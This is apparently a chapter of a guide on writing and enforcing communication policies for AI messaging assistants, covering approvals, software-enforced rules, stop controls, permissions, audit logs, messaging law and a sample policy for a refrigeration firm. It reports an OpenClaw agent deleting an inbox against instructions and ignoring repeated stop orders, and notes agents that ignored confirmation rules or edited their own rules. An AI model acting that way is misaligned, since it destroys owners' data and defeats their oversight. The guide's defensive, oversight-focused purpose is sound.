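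Required approvals should not count toward an agent's question budget. When an agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues used up its budget, it carried on with reasonable defaults. Defaults are fine for choosing a colour, but not for sending an accusation to everyone in the owner's address book. If approvals counted, an agent that had used up its budget on trivial questions would have to act without permission or abandon the task. The software should also hold the action until the user approves it, and treat silence as a refusal. This should not be left to the agent, because at least one has ignored a written instruction to confirm before acting.

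Warnings about serious harm should be exempt too, for example when a neighbour emails about a leak, an account shows signs of a break-in, or the assistant discovers it has sent a message to the wrong person. The owner can't ask about a problem they don't know exists, and a delay may make it worse. These warnings still need their own rate limit.

A notice that the assistant has stopped working or couldn't finish something important shouldn't count either, because without it the owner may assume that all is well. Answers to the owner's questions also shouldn't count, since the owner is waiting for them.

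Exempt messages still take up the user's attention. In the customer-service tests they averaged 3.7 per conversation, more than the number of optional questions agents asked when they had no limit. If each exempt message had counted as one unit, the budgets would have reduced the total attention used by only 17% to 38%, instead of 36% to 73%. The operator should keep the list of exemptions short and not let the agent add to it. If a security warning ends by asking whether the owner would also like a weekly summary, the software should count the message against the budget.

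## Writing a communication policy and enforcing it

A communication policy is the operator's set of rules on whom the assistant may address, where, when, about what and under whose name. An operator who has chosen scopes, mention rules and message caps already has a policy, though perhaps not a written one. Writing it down helps expose gaps. Chris Boyd, for example, had set the content and time of his news digest but had no working rule about who else might get a message.

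The policy has to answer at least these questions:

- Whom may the assistant write to, and may it ever write first?
- Which channels may it read, and in which may it post?
- Which subjects may it handle alone, and which must it leave to a person?
- At what hours may it send, in whose time zone, and what is urgent enough to override them?
- Whose name does a message carry, and does the recipient learn that software wrote it?
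- Which messages need approval, from whom, and what happens if nobody answers?
- Who may change the answers?

The subjects an assistant may discuss are the hardest part of the policy to define. A sensible start is to keep it away from subjects where its statements could commit the operator, such as prices, refunds and legal claims. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its website's chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares.

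### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

An operator can write a rule into the model's instructions or build it into the software that carries out the model's requests. If a rule against emailing customers before eight in the morning is only in the instructions, it depends on the model having the correct time, applying the rule, identifying the recipient as a customer, and rejecting any argument for an exception. Software can check the time, look up the address in a customer list, and block the email. It will do the same when the model makes a mistake or is hijacked, or when the operator switches to another model.

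Software can reliably check only what it has as data, such as a message's recipient, channel and time, who requested it, and how many messages have already been sent. It can't tell a tactful message from a rude one, so rules about tone and urgency usually stay in the prompt. The operator should consider what would happen if the model ignored those rules. A clumsy greeting does little harm, but a letter that admits fault to an angry client could be expensive, so a person should approve it before it is sent.

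According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), owners of its always-on agents, called dots, set their preferences as Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

Enforced rules can also change without the operator noticing. Until late February 2026, OpenClaw's periodic checks sent their results by default to the conversation the owner had used last. OpenClaw then changed the default to no destination, partly to stop these checks from spamming people's direct messages (OpenClaw, 2026). That was a better default, but an owner who relied on the old one would have stopped getting alerts. Operators should retest their rules after each update.

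### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known failure of a rule given in a prompt happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. After using OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox, she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

The agent began deleting mail. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about it and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. Its notes described trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep, and looping until the old mail was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

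Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that the director lost hundreds of emails. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference in March that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's notes describe a smaller deletion.

Yue blamed compaction, in which software replaces earlier material in a long session with a shorter summary. This happens when the session fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction was lost in the process. The agent would then still have had the job of clearing out old mail, but not the instruction to wait.

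This explanation is plausible, and it fits the routine's earlier success on a small inbox. But it is Yue's own diagnosis, and the public accounts don't include the shortened context, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Before the incident, Yue had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one. Such an instruction could have encouraged the agent to act even if her condition was still in its context. The agent later said that it had violated her instructions, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because models often agree with complaints.

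Compaction doesn't explain why Yue's later messages failed either, because she sent them while the deletion was under way. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported readers' claims that OpenClaw had a hard-coded stop command, the word "stop", which Yue never sent by itself. The OpenClaw release numbered for 24 February, the day after her posts appeared on Willison's site, supports the readers' account. It added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the messages that halt a run. Yue had typed both, though the release notes don't mention her. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might well have failed even after the change.

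OpenClaw most likely passed her orders to the model as ordinary chat messages. She had a working stop command but didn't know its wording, and few people would look it up while their mail was disappearing.

The agent then wrote itself a "hard rule" to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. It saved the rule in a memory file that survives compaction, which is better than an instruction in the chat, but the model can still fail to follow it. Yue could have enforced her condition by giving the agent read-only access to the mailbox. The agent could still have made its suggestions, and she could have deleted the mail herself.

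### A stop control that doesn't depend on the model

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises companies to ask how quickly they can stop an agent once it is connected to their business. For a messaging assistant, seconds matter, because nobody can recall most of what it sends. Yue's case suggests several requirements for the control:

- It works outside the model. Software acts on the command before the model reads it, so the model has no chance to misunderstand or argue.
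- It works from a phone, and by a route other than the assistant's own chat, which may be busy or broken.
- It needs no exact wording. A button is better than a phrase.
- It ends the current run and cancels queued messages, scheduled jobs and any other agents the assistant has started.
- It cuts off the credential at the service itself. An owner can unlink a device in WhatsApp's own settings, for example, which works even if the assistant's computer doesn't respond.
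- Only a person can start the assistant again.

The operator should also rehearse stopping the assistant by starting a harmless task that sends ten messages to a test account, pressing stop after the third, and counting how many more arrive.

Claude Tag's stop controls differ in how much they cover and how easily they can be undone. A working session in Slack has a Stop button. Members can also mute Claude or remove it from a channel, but somebody can invite it back. According to Anthropic, if an administrator turns off the channel's switch, Claude stays silent there even if it is invited again. When the switch for all of Slack is off, Claude still responds in any workspace or channel whose own switch is on.

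The most drastic options can destroy evidence. Uninstalling the app deletes the workspace's Claude data. Removing a channel's settings entry deletes the channel's sessions, memory and scheduled jobs, but Claude may keep answering there with access inherited from the workspace. In an emergency, it is better to turn off the channel's switch, which deletes nothing, and to save the records before removing anything.

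### Who may change the rules

Claude Tag divides control among four groups. Two of them, Claude Tag admins and channel managers, exist only on the Enterprise plan.

| Role | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Channel member | How readily Claude replies in the channel; which untagged messages it should answer; the channel's scheduled jobs |
| Channel manager | The above, plus the model, instructions, code repositories and most credentials for channels assigned to them |
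| Claude Tag admin | Access bundles for any channel; whether Claude is on; limited access in channels with guests |
| Owner | All of the above, plus who may use Claude, whether it answers direct messages, and full access in channels with guests |

Despite the title, someone with the ordinary Admin role in a company's Claude account has only a channel member's powers over Claude Tag unless an Owner grants more.

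This division mostly follows the good principle that making an assistant quieter should be easy and giving it more reach should be hard. The people who receive its messages know best when it is a nuisance, while an administrator can better judge the risk of a new credential. The exception is Claude's automatic replies, which members can switch on as easily as off. Administrators can lock this setting, but as Anthropic describes it, the lock prevents members from switching replies off as well as on. A separate lock that only prevented members from making Claude more talkative would be more useful.

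Unlike the laboratory agent Ash, the assistant should not be able to change its own rules. An operator can keep the policy in a file the assistant can read but not edit, and keep the settings behind a login the assistant doesn't have.

### What the logs must record

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that, after Yue's posts, Crawford called for an audit of the whole "agent train". She wanted it to record what went wrong and who was responsible, so that companies couldn't simply blame the algorithm.

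For each message, such a record needs the event that started the run, the requester's verified account, the material the model read, the exact text and recipients, and the name of anyone who approved it. It also needs the version of the policy in force at the time. If the software shortened the context, the record should include the text from before and after. Having both versions would have settled the question about Yue's instruction. The log should also include blocked and withheld messages.

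When a channel manager changes a credential in Claude Tag, the company's audit log shows the channel and the role that allowed the change. For changes to other settings, such as the channel's instructions, the log shows which fields changed but not the new values, so a company should keep dated copies of its instructions elsewhere. These log entries don't appear on Claude Tag's Activity page, which covers scheduled work, memory and network events, so an investigator has to check both the log and the page.

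The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete its logs. They will contain private messages, so the operator has to limit who can read them and set how long to keep them. Somebody also has to read the logs promptly, which Anthropic failed to do with the false police tip.

### Platform rules and law

Messaging platforms set some of the limits. On WhatsApp, a business can reply freely for 24 hours after a customer's last message. After that, it can send only templates that WhatsApp has approved, and only to people who have agreed to hear from it. A customer-service assistant that finds an answer on the third day therefore can't send it as an ordinary message. WhatsApp's terms for personal accounts prohibit bulk and automated messaging, so someone who links an assistant to a personal number may lose the account.

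Meta has also limited follow-ups from the chatbots people create in its AI Studio. Under rules that became public in July 2025, a bot could send a follow-up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the bot had to stop. An operator could easily apply that last rule on any channel.

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers commercial email, including email to other businesses, but doesn't require prior consent. The sender has to use honest headers and subject lines, give a postal address, offer a way to opt out, and honour an opt-out within ten business days. A reply about an existing order is mostly exempt from these rules, but it can become commercial if the assistant fills it with a sales pitch. The operator needs one opt-out list that the sending software checks,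 because a model may not keep track of who has unsubscribed.

Phone calls face stricter rules. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires consent before someone calls a mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. At the lower rate, 500 unlawful calls by an assistant could cost its operator $250,000. Text messages can fall under the same law, but courts have disagreed about parts of it, so a firm that plans to send marketing texts should get legal advice.

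Duties to disclose that a sender is an AI vary by jurisdiction. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. California's narrower bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It probably wouldn't cover a thank-you note to a programmer. An operator who labels every automated message doesn't have to work out which law applies to each recipient, and adding the label takes almost no effort.

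### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both documents cover limits that operators set. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the developers' constraints. An operator who builds an assistant on OpenAI's models can therefore forbid it to write to customers, and the model should follow that rule even when an employee asks for an exception.

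*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Model Spec with the previous version. OpenAI now tells its models not to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly, which would cover an assistant that asks another agent to send a message for it. Models should also support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down. But users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could alter. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though the AI model he consulted replied that it made no practical difference. An operator who doesn't want users to override the rule should restate it in its own instructions and enforce it in software.

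Two of OpenAI's examples concern messages. In the first, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that they could regret it and suggest waiting until morning, but it shouldn't treat its guess about their later feelings as their decision or quietly hold the email back. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes the second, in which a user asks for a message to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The model should leave out her pregnancy, which she mentioned in another conversation.

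Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to treat an operator's instructions much as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer. Claude should follow restrictions even without a stated reason if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. Operators can narrow what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should treat instructions in an email as information about the email, not as orders. Anthropic also tells Claude not to substitute a different action for the one requested, and says the moment before a destructive step is usually the best time to stop and ask.

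An operator whose rules match these documents is probably asking for behaviour the companies have trained their models for. But the documents describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

### A policy for a forty-person firm

A hypothetical firm of forty people repairs refrigeration equipment for restaurants and pharmacies. Two engineers are on call each night. The firm wants an assistant to draft replies to customers, answer staff questions in Slack and notice emergencies.

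| Channel | Reads | Posts | Unprompted messages | Hours | Cap | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inbox | All new mail | Replies to the sender only | None | Weekdays 08:00–18:00, or when the on-call engineer releases a reply | 60 a day | Every reply |
| #service, a staff channel | Everything | Answers to mentions | One digest at 08:30 | Answers at any time; digest on weekdays | 40 a day | None |
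| Direct messages with staff | Messages sent to it | Answers | None | Any time | 20 an hour | None |
| Texts to on-call engineers | Acknowledgements | Alerts in a fixed format | Emergencies only | Any time | 2 per customer and 6 in total each night | None |
| Everything else, including web forms, staff's own mail and channels shared with customers | No | No | None | Never | 0 | Needs a change of policy |

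The firm enforces every column in software. The prompt covers only what counts as an emergency, how to write to customers, and which subjects to leave to a person, such as refunds and liability. Staff approve customer replies because the firm could lose a client over a wrong one. To limit approval fatigue, the firm doesn't require approval for answers in #service, where colleagues can correct a mistake.

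In Slack, the assistant posts under its own name. Customer replies come from the support address, carry the name of the employee who approved them, and state that software drafted the text. Any employee can mute the assistant or stop it. Only the operations manager can widen its access, and only after a second person agrees. The two of them review the table every three months.

One drawback of the policy is that the assistant can't remind customers who forgot to confirm an appointment, because it can't write first. If the firm wants these reminders, it can add them as a fixed template with its own cap.

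### A customer email at 2 a.m.

At 02:04 on a Tuesday, a pharmacy emails the support address to report that its vaccine fridge has reached 11°C, above the usual limit of 8°C. The pharmacy wants an engineer immediately and asks the firm to copy the reply to its insurer.

1. The mail software confirms that the sender's address isn't forged, finds it on the customer list and checks that the email isn't an automatic reply. It sends a receipt that an employee wrote in advance, which states that the reply is automatic and gives the emergency phone number. No model is involved, and each address gets at most one receipt a day.
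2. The software starts a run and gives the model the email and this pharmacy's records, but no other customer's.
3. The model decides that this is an emergency. Its alert tool accepts only a customer number and one of five fault types. The software looks up who is on call, writes the text message and checks the cap.
4. The engineer's phone buzzes at 02:05. If she doesn't acknowledge the alert within ten minutes, the software texts her colleague.
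5. The model also drafts a reply to the pharmacy and the insurer. The software removes the insurer, because replies may go only to the sender, and holds the draft. The engineer can release it from her phone, but she rings the pharmacy instead.
6. The 08:30 digest lists the call, and the log shows each step, including the recipient that the software removed.

If the pharmacy had only wanted a copy of an invoice, it would have received the receipt at 02:04 without anyone being woken, and the draft would have waited until an employee approved it after eight.

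The model's judgment in the third step is the weak point. If it mistakes the email for a routine complaint, the vaccines may spoil. The speaking threshold from the earlier example shows how cautious it should be. Suppose that a needless alert costs 10, a justified one is worth 400, and missing an emergency costs 600. The assistant should then send an alert if the probability of an emergency is above

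10 / (400 + 600 + 10) ≈ 0.01.

The assistant should wake the engineer even if it estimates only a 2% chance that something is wrong. The firm can make some of these decisions without the model, for example by sending an alert whenever a pharmacy's email contains the word "vaccine" or "temperature". The phone number in the receipt gives the customer another way to get help. A threshold this low will produce false alarms, and the firm should count them to guard against alert fatigue.

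The cap can also fail. In a regional power cut, seven pharmacies might write within a few minutes. If the engineers are slow to acknowledge, each pharmacy uses two texts, and the nightly limit of six runs out after three pharmacies. The firm could raise the limit, but a malfunctioning assistant could then send more needless texts. It would be better for the software to send one last message when the cap is reached, telling both engineers that more alerts are waiting and that they should open the inbox.
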